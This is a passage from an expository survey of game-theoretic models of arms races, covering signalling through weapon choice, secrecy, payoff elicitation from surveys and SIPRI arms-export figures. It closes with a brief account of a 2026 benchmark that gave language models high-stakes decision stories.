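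Statements by a third party can make aggression more likely. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) adds an extremist who wants his own country to act aggressively and knows how its leader would react. He makes a provocative statement only if it will push a hesitant leader into aggression. The statement alarms the rival, and the leader is then alarmed by how he expects the rival to react. The extremist's silence also does harm, because the rival realises it may mean that the leader is already aggressive. Neither country can safely ignore the extremist while it expects the other to respond to him.

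### When both states may misread the situation

*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) reaches a much less hopeful conclusion about talk. In its model, neither state has private motives, but the states may misjudge which game they are in. They are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if current military technology favours attack and a Stag Hunt if it favours defence. Each state makes its own estimate of the balance between attack and defence. In the simplest case, the two estimates differ by at most a small margin, with every difference in that range equally likely.

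Readings here are measured in units of that margin, and restraint in the Stag Hunt pays only if the rival is at least 8/9 likely to show it. A state with a reading below −1 is sure it is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so it builds. A state considering restraint must be at least 8/9 sure that its rival's reading is above −1. Since the rival's reading could be up to one unit lower than the state's own, the state needs a reading of at least −0.22. The rival faces the same problem and will hold back only if its reading is also at least −0.22, which raises the requirement to 0.56. Repeating this reasoning raises it to 1.33, then 2.11, and so on without end.

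No reading is therefore high enough for restraint. A state may be certain that it is in a Stag Hunt, and that its rival is certain of this too, and still build because of a doubt several layers further down in their beliefs about each other's beliefs. Better intelligence makes the required reading rise by less at each step, but it still rises. If restraint needed less than 50% confidence, the required reading would fall at each step instead, and restraint could survive. Jervis's payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, treated as amounts, put the confidence needed at exactly 50%.

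Talk often fails to stop the states from building. Acharya and Ramsay assume that each state is better off if its rival holds back, whether or not it builds itself. They prove that if only one state can send messages, and has a limited number of them, both states always build. If both can send messages but each has only two, both still build when states need to be more than 7/8 confident that their rival will hold back before doing so themselves, as they do here. They do not settle what would happen with a richer exchange.

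The two models give different results about talk because they differ in what is unknown. When costs are private, some types of state care more about knowing what the rival will do and others care more about keeping it unarmed, so they send different messages. Acharya and Ramsay's model lacks that difference, and a state that is about to build sends whatever message is most likely to make its rival hold back. Acharya and Ramsay think their assumptions fit the period before the First World War better than the period before the Second. Governments were unsure about the advantages of attacking first before the First World War, while the problem before the Second was what Germany wanted.

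A government probably would not reason through ten layers of belief, and Acharya and Ramsay do not take the layers literally. They treat them as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how their counterparts see them. Read that way, the model shows how little suspicion is needed to prevent restraint, but it does not measure how suspicious real governments are.

### When uncertainty restrains

Fear spreads in these models because a state is more willing to build weapons if it expects its rival to build them. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* also analyses the case where a state gains more from arming alone than it loses from being caught unarmed. The state then becomes less willing to build as its rival becomes more likely to build, as in the game of Chicken.

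In the invented warship example, adopting the new ship is worth 19.4 to a state whose rival keeps the old one, but only 13.9 if the rival adopts it too. Suppose each state alone knows its own fixed cost of switching, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30. If p is the probability that the rival switches, a state switches when its cost is below 19.4 − 5.6p. In equilibrium, each state switches if its cost is below 16.4, which has a probability of about 55%.

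Two states that both have a cost of 18 will therefore keep their old ships. Each would like to be the only one with the new ship, but the risk that the other will also switch deters it. If they knew each other's costs, one of them would switch in any equilibrium where neither randomises. Uncertainty does not always restrain them, however. If both costs are 15, both states switch and each nets 10, although either could have had 11.1 by keeping its old ship.

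Of the hawkish and pacifist extremists, only the pacifist has influence here. Suppose he organises a peace rally in his own country when its leader is inclined to build but could be deterred. The rally makes the rival more willing to build, and the leader, expecting this, decides not to. The leader would ban such rallies if he could, because they leave him worse off and his rival better off.

Uncertainty about what a state has built can also keep the peace. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström describe a small country that decides how much to invest in weapons of mass destruction, while a major power decides whether to attack it. The small country does not know whether the major power is greedy or fearful. A greedy power wants the small country's resources and attacks if the country is probably unarmed, while a fearful power worries about the weapons and attacks if the country is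 probably armed.

Suppose the greedy power attacks if the chance that the country is armed is below 40%, and the fearful one attacks if that chance is above 60%. If the country invests enough for a 50% chance of getting weapons and keeps the result secret, neither type will attack. If inspectors revealed the result, the greedy type would attack an unarmed country and the fearful type would attack an armed one. But if the greedy power attacked below 60% and the fearful one above 40%, no amount of secrecy would deter both.

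### Repeated races with hidden costs

A state that repeatedly decides whether to build has another reason for caution, because building now may provoke a rival that would otherwise have held back. In *Arms Races and War*, Balsgaard (2016) captures this by repeating Baliga and Sjöström's model indefinitely, with nuclear weapons in mind. As in the simple repeated game, each state holds back until one builds, and after that both build in every period. The exceptions are pacifist states, whose cost of building is so high that they never build, even against an armed rival.

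Take costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.1 from building alone, and states that weight the next period at 0.9. Balsgaard's formulas give the following shares of states that build at the start:

| | Decision made once | Decision repeated |
|---|---|---|
| **20% of states are pacifist** | 33% | 3% |
| **40% of states are pacifist** | 20% | 5% |

Most weapons building disappears when states decide repeatedly instead of once. Having more pacifist states gives the others less to fear if the decision is made only once, but if it is repeated, it lowers the chance of punishment and so makes aggressive states more tempted to build. Balsgaard concludes that a state should not unconditionally rule out acquiring nuclear weapons.

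The same kind of threat can deter building in the earlier example where everyone built. With a loss of 1.2 there are no pacifists, so retaliation is certain. The repeated game then has an equilibrium in which only about 1% of types build at the start. But everyone building in every period is also an equilibrium, and the model does not explain why states would settle on the peaceful one.

Balsgaard offers the model as one explanation of why so few countries acquired nuclear weapons after 1945. Alternatives include pressure from existing nuclear powers. He says the model suits rivals of similar strength rather than a weak state facing a strong one. It assumes that a state can see at the end of each period whether its rival has built, so a secret programme would weaken the threat that keeps the peace.

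### Whether better information would help

If not knowing a rival's motives can cause an arms race, knowing them should help prevent one. *Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace* (1988) supports this for the extreme case in which both sides have complete information. It models conflict as a sequence of decisions and finds that peaceful intentions are enough for peace in that case, but not otherwise. It also finds that a state that stops arming can sometimes bring on violence.

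In another part of his thesis, written with Thomas Jensen, Balsgaard studied a state that makes a demand without knowing how willing its rival is to fight. In that model, complete information removes the risk of war, but a somewhat better estimate of the rival's willingness can increase the risk.

Governments may also be unsure what they themselves stand to gain. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models a confrontation in which each side decides how long to hold out while the risk of disaster grows. The side that concedes gets a safe payoff of 1, the other gets 1 plus the benefit of winning, and both get nothing if disaster comes first. Each side knows only its own estimate of what winning is worth to it.

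Sorokin and Winter proved that when the two sides start out alike, better knowledge of their own stakes makes peace more likely. A side that learns it has little to gain gives up sooner, and one concession is enough to end the confrontation. If the two sides' estimates of the benefit are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, their formulas imply an 84% probability that one side concedes in time. If better information spreads the estimates evenly from 0 to 1, with the same average, the probability rises to 87%. Higher stakes make peace less likely, and the probability falls to 62% if the estimates run from 1 to 2.

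The model describes escalation, so it applies to an arms race only if either state can drop out along the way and the danger grows until one does. Even then, better information can make disaster more likely. Sorokin and Winter show that this can happen when the two sides start from unequal positions and only one side learns slightly more about its own stakes.

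## What a choice of weapon reveals about a state's aims

In the models of hidden motives discussed so far, a government could only build or hold back, and it could explain its motives only through statements that had no direct effect on its payoff. Real governments also choose *which* weapon to build. If a state that wants safety and a state that wants conquest would choose different weapons, their rivals can learn something from the choice that they could not learn from a promise.

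According to O'Neill's summary, Jervis argued that a weapon with no role in offensive campaigns would end the security dilemma, because a state could protect itself without making its rival less safe. Most weapons, however, are useful for both attack and defence.

### What makes a weapon defensive

Between the world wars, delegates to disarmament conferences spent much of their time trying to distinguish offensive arms from defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought the answer depended on whether you were holding the weapon or facing it. A committee of military experts was more hopeful and proposed mobility as a test, since fortresses and fixed guns can keep an enemy out but cannot be used to invade.

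Jervis's discussion of tanks suggests another test, which is whether a state would want the weapon even if its rival had none. Better use of French tanks might have stopped the German advance in 1940, so tanks were useful in defence. But France needed them only because Germany had them, whereas Germany needed them to break through the French lines whether or not France had any.

Missiles on submarines can almost be considered purely defensive, although they can destroy cities. Land-based missiles can hit the other side's missiles before they are launched, so each side's build-up threatens the other's. Submarine missiles are of little use against submarines that nobody can find, so each side can add to its own without forcing the other to respond. A state would need anti-submarine forces to threaten its rival's submarines, and it can reassure the rival by not building them. But it may also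 want those forces to protect its merchant ships.

Whether a rival can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones is a separate question from whether attack or defence has the advantage. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, examines the second question in a model where both states' motives are known. In each period, a state can add one unit of arms, and it can conquer its rival if it has at least m times as many units. If the states are patient and value conquest enough relative to the cost of arms, both build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. Each stops at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(m − 1), which is one unit if an attacker needs three times the defender's force, three if it needs 1.5 times as much, and eleven if it needs 1.1 times as much.

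### Two kinds of army

In the late 1980s, when the armies of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact faced each other in Europe, several researchers asked whether both sides could switch to forces designed only for defence. They started from the "defence efficiency hypothesis", the idea that such forces use a defender's natural advantages, such as cover, more efficiently than forces that must also be able to attack.

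*The Defence Efficiency Hypothesis and Conventional Stability in Europe* (Huber and Hofmann, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of stability that such a switch might bring. Arms-race stability concerns what a side must do to maintain its security, such as modernising its forces. Crisis stability means that neither side sees an advantage in attacking first.

Avenhaus and colleagues modelled the question as a game. As O'Neill describes it, two governments each choose offence-oriented or defence-oriented weapons, and each observes the other's choice to judge whether its rival has aggressive intentions. In a 1991 version, they assumed that the hypothesis was true and compared three situations: both sides know each other's intentions, only one side knows the other's, and each side can only assign a subjective probability to the other's intentions.

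An invented example shows why these situations can lead to different choices. State one wants only safety. Against a peaceful rival, defensive forces are worth 10 to it and offensive forces 7, because offensive forces would alarm the rival. Against an aggressive rival, defensive forces are worth only 4, since they cannot retake lost ground, and offensive forces are worth 6. If state one knows its rival's intentions, it builds defensive forces against a peaceful rival and offensive forces against an aggressive one. If it thinks the rival is aggressive with probability t, its average payoffs are:

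- defensive forces: 10 − 6t
- offensive forces: 7 − t

Defensive forces are better when t is below 3/5. If specialised defences are efficient enough to be worth 6.5 against an aggressive rival instead of 4, state one does better with defensive forces whatever its rival intends. The hypothesis, if true, therefore makes a defensive posture safer, and if defences are efficient enough, a state can adopt that posture without first working out what its rival wants.

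### When the choice works as a signal

*Gorby Games* (Güth and van Damme, 1990) combines the same hypothesis with an analysis of disarmament campaigns. According to O'Neill, it studies how a government's choice of force structure can signal its intent. The title alludes to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that he would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe without waiting for a treaty. A United Nations study, *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), also examines unilateral initiatives.

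The logic of such a signal fits in a small invented example. A state chooses its forces, and its rival sees them and then decides whether to hold back. Defensive forces earn the rival's restraint, which is worth R to the state, and have no other value. Offensive forces earn no restraint. They are worth 2 to a state that wants only safety and 8 to one that wants conquest. The choices depend on R as follows:

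| Worth of restraint, R | State that wants safety | State that wants conquest | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Offensive | Offensive | Nothing |
| **5** | Defensive | Offensive | The state's type |
| **9** | Defensive | Defensive | Nothing |

R is the benefit a state receives from its rival in return for building defensive forces. A state that wants conquest gives up 8 by building them, so it would not imitate a peaceful state when R is 5, but it would when R is 9. The choice reveals the state's type only if R is between 2 and 8. A rival that offers more in return for defensive forces may therefore learn less from seeing them.

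So far, we have assumed that the rival always rewards defensive forces. But when both types of state build them, the rival learns nothing from the choice and must rely on its earlier belief. Suppose it holds back only if it is at least 60% sure that the state wants safety, since a state that wants conquest might rearm later. If it was 80% sure at the start, it still holds back, and both types build defensive forces.

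If it was only 40% sure, that outcome breaks down. With R still at 9, the equilibrium is partly random:

- A state that wants safety always builds defensive forces.
- A state that wants conquest builds them with probability 4/9.
- The rival rewards defensive forces with probability 8/9.

When the rival sees defensive forces, its confidence that the state does not want conquest rises from 40% to 60%, because 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 4/9) = 0.6. At 60%, the rival expects to do equally well whether or not it holds back. A state that wants conquest is also indifferent between the two kinds of forces, because defensive forces give it an expected payoff of 9 × 8/9 = 8, the same as offensive forces. Defensive forces are therefore some evidence that a state does not want conquest, but two in five of the states that choose them want it.

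Officials who start with different beliefs can also draw different conclusions from the same forces. Suppose two officials agree that a state seeking conquest would imitate a peaceful one with probability 4/9, but one was initially 80% confident that the state wanted safety and the other only 20%. After seeing defensive forces, the first is 90% confident and the second 36%. If restraint requires 60% confidence, only the first will favor it, although both have reasoned correctly.

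### Weapons with more than one use

In the example, an aggressor gained only its rival's restraint from building defensive forces, but real aggressors have other uses for them. According to Churchill, Germany's foreign minister said in 1936 that the countries of Central Europe would rethink their foreign policies once German fortifications could keep France out. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 depended on air defences that covered the battlefield.

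If defensive forces are worth 4 to the aggressor in addition to any restraint they earn, then with an R of 5 the aggressor gets 9 from defensive forces and 8 from offensive ones. It therefore builds the same forces as a peaceful state, and its rival can no longer tell the two types apart by their weapons.

A peaceful state may want offensive weapons. It may need to retake territory lost at the start of a war, or it may have promised to attack if its rival invades an ally. If offensive forces are worth 6 to it instead of 2, it too builds them when R is 5, and its rival may mistake it for an aggressor.

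Some platforms also change roles too easily to reveal much about a state's aims. The modular vehicles in the simulated fleet contests could switch from transport to combat, so building them would do little to reassure a rival.

In the 1930s, the British foreign secretary Sir John Simon answered objections like Madariaga's by arguing that, even without a fine dividing line, practical people could recognise weapons that were well to one side. Probability supports his argument, because an imperfect signal can still be useful. Suppose 80% of peaceful states and 40% of aggressive ones would choose a certain coastal defence ship. A rival that thought the two types equally likely would become 67% confident of peaceful aims after seeing the ship. That may be enough for a small concession, though not for a large one.

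The quantity of weapons can be a worse guide to a state's aims than their type. Fearon analyses an arms race between a "greedy" state, which values conquest, and a "security seeker", which does not. The security seeker wants arms to deter an attack. The greedy state has no reason to pay for a large army that it will not be able to use. Both randomise between building and waiting, but the security seeker arms more on average, so an outsider who judged the two by the size of their arsenals would suspect the wrong one of wanting conquest.

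In that race, each state knows the other's motives, so neither is sending a signal. Fearon points out that models by Kydd and Slantchev treat arming as a possible signal of hidden motives or costs of war. But these models allow only one round of arming, so they cannot show how a rival's beliefs would change over a long race.

A state may also buy a weapon to show toughness rather than peaceful aims, and what observers infer from the purchase then depends on what they expect. O'Neill describes a model by Nalebuff in which a government can take a conspicuous action, such as buying a weapon. The action has a known benefit of 0.25 and a cost that only the government knows, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A reputation for low costs is worth up to 0.5. In one equilibrium, governments with costs below 0.5 act, and observers think they are tough. In another, nobody acts, because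 observers would see the action as an attempt to hide weakness.

Game theorists have rules for rejecting unreasonable beliefs, and one of them eliminates the equilibrium in which nobody acts. But whether foreign governments interpret a weapons purchase as the rules require is a historical question. O'Neill found that the few scholars who had studied how such messages were received did not support governments' elaborate schemes for showing resolve.

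### Ships that outlast governments

A choice of weapon can reveal, at best, the aims of the government that makes it, but the ships may serve for thirty years. If there is a 3% chance each year that an aggressive government will take power, the chance that one does so within thirty years is about 60%. Even a perfect signal of the current government's aims would therefore be a weak guide to the aims of later governments that control the fleet.

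Defensive weapons also limit what a later government can do, even if its aims differ from its predecessor's. A new leader who inherits minefields and coastal guns cannot invade with them, but could abandon a predecessor's promise of peace. If an invasion fleet takes eight years to build and the rival can see the shipyards, the rival has up to eight years to respond. Jervis counts this warning as a benefit in its own right, since it lets peaceful states keep fewer arms in the meantime.

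A peaceful government that builds offensive platforms for a good reason leaves them to its successors, so even a rival that completely trusts the present leaders has grounds for concern.

### What a rival is allowed to see

A choice of weapon can influence a rival only if the rival knows about it. A government that wants to reassure its rival may therefore have to give up the advantage that secrecy brought in the arms-market game.

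*Conceal or Reveal?* describes the dilemma of a state that wants to impress its rival with military capabilities that depend on secrecy. If the state reveals them, the rival may find countermeasures, but if it conceals them, the rival will not know the real balance of power and will make no concessions. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the Department of Defense would reveal some capabilities to deter attack and conceal others to keep an advantage in war.

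A rival that knows a state keeps some of its weapons secret has to allow for what it has not been shown. Ten new coastal defence ships are less reassuring if the state may also be building landing craft in secret. According to *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, the practice of routinely concealing advances in military technology is barely older than the twentieth century.

### Why hidden strength may come out

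A state may also hide how strong it is. Sobel (1992), in *How (and When) to Communicate with Enemies*, considers two countries in an arms race, where an attack is certain to succeed if the attacker has more weapons. In the version that O'Neill describes, each government knows its own strength and can prove it to the other. Both decide whether to do so, and each then attacks or takes up a defensive posture. From best to worst, the outcomes for a government are:

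1. Both attack and it wins.
2. It attacks a defender and wins.
3. Both defend, so there is no war.
4. It defends and loses.
5. Both attack and it loses.

Both governments are aggressive, since each prefers victory to peace, but both may gain from secrecy. In an invented example, the five outcomes have payoffs of 3, 2, 0, −6 and −10, and an attacker that loses to a defender also gets −10. Each government's strength is equally likely to be anywhere in the same range. If both keep their strength secret, a government attacks only if it is in the top third of that range. War then breaks out 56% of the time, and the average payoff is about −1.3. If both reveal their strength, the stronger always attacks, so war is certain and the average payoff falls to −2.

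Sobel argues that governments nevertheless give up their secrecy. Suppose strength runs from 0 to 100, and governments above 60 reveal theirs while the rest stay silent. If a government at 59 stays silent, its rival will assume its strength is about 30, the average for the silent group. It fears that this will invite an attack, so it reveals its strength too. The government at 58 then has the same reason to do so. The silent group keeps losing its strongest members in this way, so no cut-off between 0 and 100 can last.

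This argument seems to assume that an attack by a weaker rival would hurt the government at 59, which the ranking of outcomes does not establish. The assumption is needed because proof of a strength of 59 can deter only weaker rivals, since stronger ones learn that they would win. In the ranking, the best outcome is defeating a rival that also attacks, so a strong government might prefer its rival to underestimate it. With the invented payoffs, no government gains by revealing its strength if all the others stay silent, so secrecy can survive. If defeating a weaker attacker did enough harm to the winner, the strongest governments would be the first to want to reveal their strength, and the silent group would begin to shrink.

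The argument also works better for proving strength than for proving peaceful aims. A government can prove it has at least 80 missiles by displaying them. To prove it has no landing craft, it would have to let inspectors search everywhere it might have hidden some, and they might find other weapons it had good reason to keep secret.

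## Where the payoff numbers come from

To use any of these models, a government would first have to assign numbers to the payoffs. Grading designs as high, medium or low, or simulating battles between them, shows roughly how weapons perform, but not how much a government values the result. To estimate that, researchers have questioned politicians and officers or inferred it from past government decisions. For the arms-market model, the obvious source is trade statistics.

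### Asking politicians what they want

For *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist Scott Plous (1985) surveyed the 100 US senators about the nuclear arms race, and 32 sent back data. He also wrote to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, which did not respond, and surveyed people who could stand in for Soviet leaders. According to O'Neill, the questionnaires asked respondents to estimate the benefits if each superpower significantly reduced its nuclear arsenal. Plous also reviewed political declarations from both countries.

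Most game theorists had modelled the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side most wants to be the only one armed. Plous's data suggested that each superpower would most like both to reduce their arsenals, but believed that the other would most like to arm alone. He called this a perceptual dilemma. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, adds that each side's worst outcome is to disarm while the other arms. This leaves some places in the rankings open. If we fill them in from the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 4 for a state's best outcome, we get:

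| | Both reduce | Only the rival arms | Only this state arms | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What each state wants** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **What its rival thinks it wants** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

A state that believes the second row expects its rival to arm whatever happens, so it arms too. Both states get their third choice, although they have the same first choice. Each then sees the other arming, as it expected, so nothing corrects the mistake.

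The second row has to be a Prisoner's Dilemma, or something close to it, for this to work. If each state thought its rival was playing Chicken, it would expect arming to make the rival back down. It would want to match its rival's choice but expect the rival to do the opposite of its own, so it would have no settled choice.

The mistake also distinguishes the perceptual dilemma from most models of hidden motives. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, some rivals really are aggressive, and each state knows how likely that is. In the perceptual dilemma, neither state is aggressive, but each misjudges how likely the other is to be.

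If Plous was right that both sides preferred mutual reductions to mutual arming, the nuclear race was not a constant-sum game, because in such a game no outcome can be better than another for both sides. This conclusion depends only on how each side ranked the outcomes, so it holds even if the senators misjudged the size of the benefits.

### How much the answers can show

The 32 senators who chose to reply may have differed from the 68 who did not. Even if all 32 had put mutual reductions first, the share of the whole Senate doing so could have been anywhere from 32 to 100%. A senator who secretly wanted American superiority also had little reason to admit it on a questionnaire. Like governments that can make claims to each other without penalty, senators who wanted superiority and senators who wanted mutual reductions could give the same answer.

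It is also unclear how to derive the United States' payoffs from those of individual senators. O'Neill cites work by Achen on the conditions under which a state acts as if it had a single set of payoffs, even though competing groups at home decide what it does. These conditions may not hold. In the market model, the majority preferences of the arms buyers formed a cycle among the four products, and majority preferences in a legislature could form a similar cycle among arms policies. Averaging the senators' ratings would hide such a cycle.

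A follow-up study in Australia put the question to federal parliamentarians, the Chamber of Commerce, the army and peace groups. Respondents saw a Prisoner's Dilemma between the superpowers more often than a perceptual dilemma. The groups differed, but respondents often saw both superpowers as aggressive and thought nuclear war was not unlikely.

This is compatible with Plous's account, even though it looks like evidence against it. Outsiders who think both superpowers want to arm alone may be making the same mistake that, according to Plous, each superpower made about the other. Plous himself asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders preferred, and he presented the results as further evidence for the perceptual dilemma. Neither survey of outsiders can settle what the leaders wanted, because both show only how the superpowers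 looked from abroad.

In a later article, Plous also accepts that the two superpowers' preferences resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma for much of the Cold War. If payoffs can change that much, a navy may order a ship under one matrix and receive it under another.

### Whether the superpowers moved blind

O'Neill has a different objection, that the matrix itself is too simple. He finds it implausible that either superpower would move without knowing anything about what the other had done.

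A state that prefers mutual reductions to every other outcome will reduce its arsenal if it sees its rival do so first. But in a perceptual dilemma, neither state wants to go first, because each expects the other to take advantage. Being able to see the rival's arsenal is therefore not enough to end the arms race.

Plous proposes that one side go first anyway, with a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives. Suppose we treat the first row of the table as amounts. A state reduces its arsenal for one period and continues only if its rival then does the same, so the time limit caps its loss. The state loses 1 point in the first period, because it gets 1 instead of 2. If the rival follows, the state gains 2 points in every later period. Over ten later periods, the first step is worth taking if the rival has more than a 5% chance of following. If being the only one to disarm were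 worth −6 instead of 1, the chance would have to be above 40%.

An experiment in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987) compared two strategies. The first matched the opponent's moves from the start, while the second cooperated unconditionally before it began matching. Matching alone cannot end an arms race, because two players who are both arming and copy each other will keep arming.

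### Turning answers into amounts

Rankings of the outcomes can show that a game is not constant-sum, but a state that is unsure of its rival's intentions also needs numerical payoffs to decide whether to hold back. Game theorists have a standard way to get these numbers from an interview, based on von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. The interviewer scores an official's best outcome as 100 and the worst as 0. For each outcome in between, the official compares getting it for certain with a gamble between the best and the worst, and the interviewer adjusts the odds until the official has no preference. If an arms race seems as good as a 30% chance of mutual reductions (the best outcome) and a 70% chance of disarming alone (the worst), the arms race scores 30.

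Suppose the same official scores arming alone at 60. Restraint is then the better choice if the rival is at least 43% likely to show restraint too. The threshold would have been 33% if the official had scored the arms race at 20, and 50% if the score had been 40. Few people could say confidently whether they would exchange an arms race for a 30% chance of disarmament but not for a 20% chance, so an interview is unlikely to determine the threshold very precisely.

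O'Neill mentions a few researchers who set the payoffs using interviews and scaling techniques. In the 1980s, Delver contacted senior officers at the Royal Netherlands Naval Academy and used Dutch work on bargaining theory to analyse how NATO's maritime strategy affected relations between the superpowers in Europe. The officers, however, served neither superpower. Lumsden, who studied the conflict in Cyprus, interviewed Greek students but could not talk to Turkish students.

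A 1959 RAND report by Goldhamer, Marshall and Leites took its estimates of Soviet payoffs entirely from the American side. They polled other RAND strategists on how much the Soviet Union would value various outcomes of a nuclear war. The report studied counterforce policy, which means aiming at the enemy's weapons instead of its cities, and set out the possible decisions as a tree with several stages. O'Neill thinks the report was probably the most influential analysis of a specific military situation in the literature he reviewed. But it left out some of the payoffs and probabilities needed to define a game, including the payoff for an American surrender, and it derived no best strategies.

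In an invented example, the Soviet Union gets 0 from leaving things as they are and −50 from a war. It considers an ultimatum that the United States would accept with probability 1/4, and that would otherwise lead to war. The ultimatum is worth sending only if the Soviet Union's payoff from an American surrender is more than 150, so we can't tell whether to expect an ultimatum without a figure for that payoff.

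The poll also measured what Americans believed about the Soviet Union, and according to Plous such beliefs could be badly wrong. For some purposes, the modeller needs these beliefs even if they are wrong, because what the United States does depends on its own payoffs and on what it thinks the Soviet Union wants. But the arms-market game and other games with a known matrix assume that both sides agree on what the payoffs are, and we cannot check that by asking only one side.

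### Working backwards from decisions

Payoffs can also come from historians' accounts. Snyder and Diesing's influential 1977 study described sixteen historical situations with matrices, most of them two by two. This method can be circular, because a modeller who knows how a crisis ended can usually find a ranking of outcomes that makes the ending an equilibrium. O'Neill points out that such a model's result doesn't count as a prediction, since the outcome was already known. A fairer test would take the payoffs from evidence written before the decision, such as the British Army's memo on the Seistan railway.

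The historical record can also mislead a modeller about what each side knew. One battle Haywood analysed was the 1944 defeat of the German Seventh Army near Avranches, which historians had credited to the American commander's foresight. In Haywood's model, each commander chooses without knowing the other's decision, but documents released later showed that the Allies knew the German decision because they had intercepted Hitler's message to his general.

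### Counting arms exports

Payoffs defined as market shares seem to avoid these problems, because they can be measured without asking anyone what they want. The best-known figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks transfers of major arms between countries. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) lists the largest exporters in 2021–25 as the United States with 42% of the total, France with 9.8%, Russia with 6.8%, Germany with 5.7% and China with 5.6%. In the previous five years, the United States had 36% and Russia had 21%.

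At first sight, the United States gained what Russia lost. But the total volume of transfers also grew by 9.2%. If we set the total for 2016–20 at 100, the volumes are roughly:

| | 2016–20 | 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|
| **All exporters** | 100 | 109 |
| **United States** | 36 | 46 |
| **Russia** | 21 | 7 |
| **United States and Russia together** | 57 | 53 |

The two rivals' combined exports fell while the market grew, so their volumes do not add up to a constant. Their combined market share was not constant either, falling from 57% in the first period to 49% in the second. Market shares add up to 100% only across all sellers, and SIPRI identified 66 of them in 2021–25.

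George and colleagues attribute most of Russia's decline to lower exports to Algeria, China and Egypt. China's imports fell by 72% as it expanded production of its own weapons. To the extent that Chinese factories replaced Russian ones, Russia lost sales that no other exporter gained. India is closer to the model because its imports fell by only 4%, but Russia's share of them dropped from 51% to 40% as India turned towards suppliers such as France, Israel and the United States.

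American arms exports grew mainly because those to Europe more than trebled. A quarter of the exports to Europe were military aid to Ukraine rather than sales. European members of NATO also bought more, partly because they felt threatened by Russia. Russia's use of its weapons had therefore enlarged the market for its rival's. In the model by Malafeyev and colleagues, however, the total number of sales is fixed at 1,000, whatever the two states do.

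### What the export figures measure

SIPRI's *Sources and methods* explains that the percentages are based on a "trend-indicator value", which represents the military resources transferred rather than the number of units sold. SIPRI starts from the known production costs of a core set of weapons and estimates the value of others by comparing their size, performance and equipment. A weapon that has already served in another country's forces is valued at 40% of a new one, or 66% if the supplier significantly refurbished it.

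In 2021, for example, France delivered six new Rafale combat aircraft to Qatar, and Italy delivered 50 second-hand Centauro armoured vehicles to Jordan. Each Rafale counts for 55 million and each used Centauro for 0.9 million, so Italy supplied 89% of the units in the two deliveries but 12% of the value. Components count as well. Russia's delivery of 200 aircraft engines to China in the same year was worth more than ten Rafales on this scale, although the engines were for aircraft that China had designed and built.

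Counting units would badly distort the arms-market game, because every product in the model has the same price and cost, while a major warship usually costs several times as much as a combat aircraft. At the end of 2025, foreign buyers had ordered or provisionally chosen 936 American combat aircraft and 11 major Chinese warships. If the United States were the state that builds aircraft and China the one that builds ships, the United States would have 99% of the market by this count.

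The percentages are also not shares of revenue. SIPRI counts gifts the same way as purchases and warns against comparing its values with sales figures. For financial data, researchers have to rely on what governments and industry report. SIPRI explains that these figures are hard to compare because governments have no agreed definition of arms and no standard method of collecting the data.

SIPRI's figures cover only weapons that pass from one country, international organisation or rebel force to another, which is their most serious gap for a model of two rivals. A Rafale that France builds for its own air force adds nothing to France's total. Malafeyev and colleagues say that the equipment in their model is not exported, so if they mean this literally, none of it would appear in the figures.

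Arms import records leave out the weapons a state makes itself, which can be most of what matters to a rival. When Israel and Iran attacked each other in 2025, Iran mostly used missiles made at home. Its recorded arms imports in 2021–25 were only 0.2% of the total for the Middle East.

Even perfect sales figures would give each state's share only for the weapons both actually built, which is one cell of the matrix. The shares in the other three cells, where one or both states build something else, would still have to come from a survey of buyers or a modeller's estimate.

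Political ties probably also make the cells more alike than the model suggests. Pakistan got 80% of its imports in 2021–25 from China, and Japan got 95% of its imports from the United States. Such buyers may never seriously consider the other supplier's products. Suppose 40% of buyers are tied to each state, and the remaining 20% choose according to the original rankings. State one's shares change from 45, 95, 65 and 15 to:

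| | State two builds M1 | State two builds M2 |
|---|---|---|
| **State one builds A1** | 49 | 59 |
| **State one builds A2** | 53 | 43 |

The best strategies stay the same, but seeing the rival's plan is now worth only two percentage points instead of ten, so the choice of product and the effort to keep it secret matter much less.

### When the wording changes the choice

Answers in interviews and surveys also depend on how the researcher describes the outcomes. Evidence for this comes from language models, text-producing AI systems that some militaries now use. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions, each built around one of six simple games.

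One story has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The defence minister of a mid-sized state is negotiating with its main rival about autonomous weapons, and must either accept verifiable limits or speed up deployment. If both states accept limits, they keep rough parity. If only the rival speeds up, its drone swarms will outmatch the minister's aircraft. If only the minister's state speeds up, it gains a decisive edge. If both speed up, they enter a dangerous arms race that is worse for both than mutual limits. One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, chose to speed up, while another, Claude Opus 4.5, chose limits.

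Cobben and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.1, to write the stories, give each outcome a payoff between −10 and 10, and filter out unsuitable stories. As a check, two people classified 30 of the stories by game without seeing the payoffs, and agreed on 26. In the main test, each model in effect played against a copy of itself.

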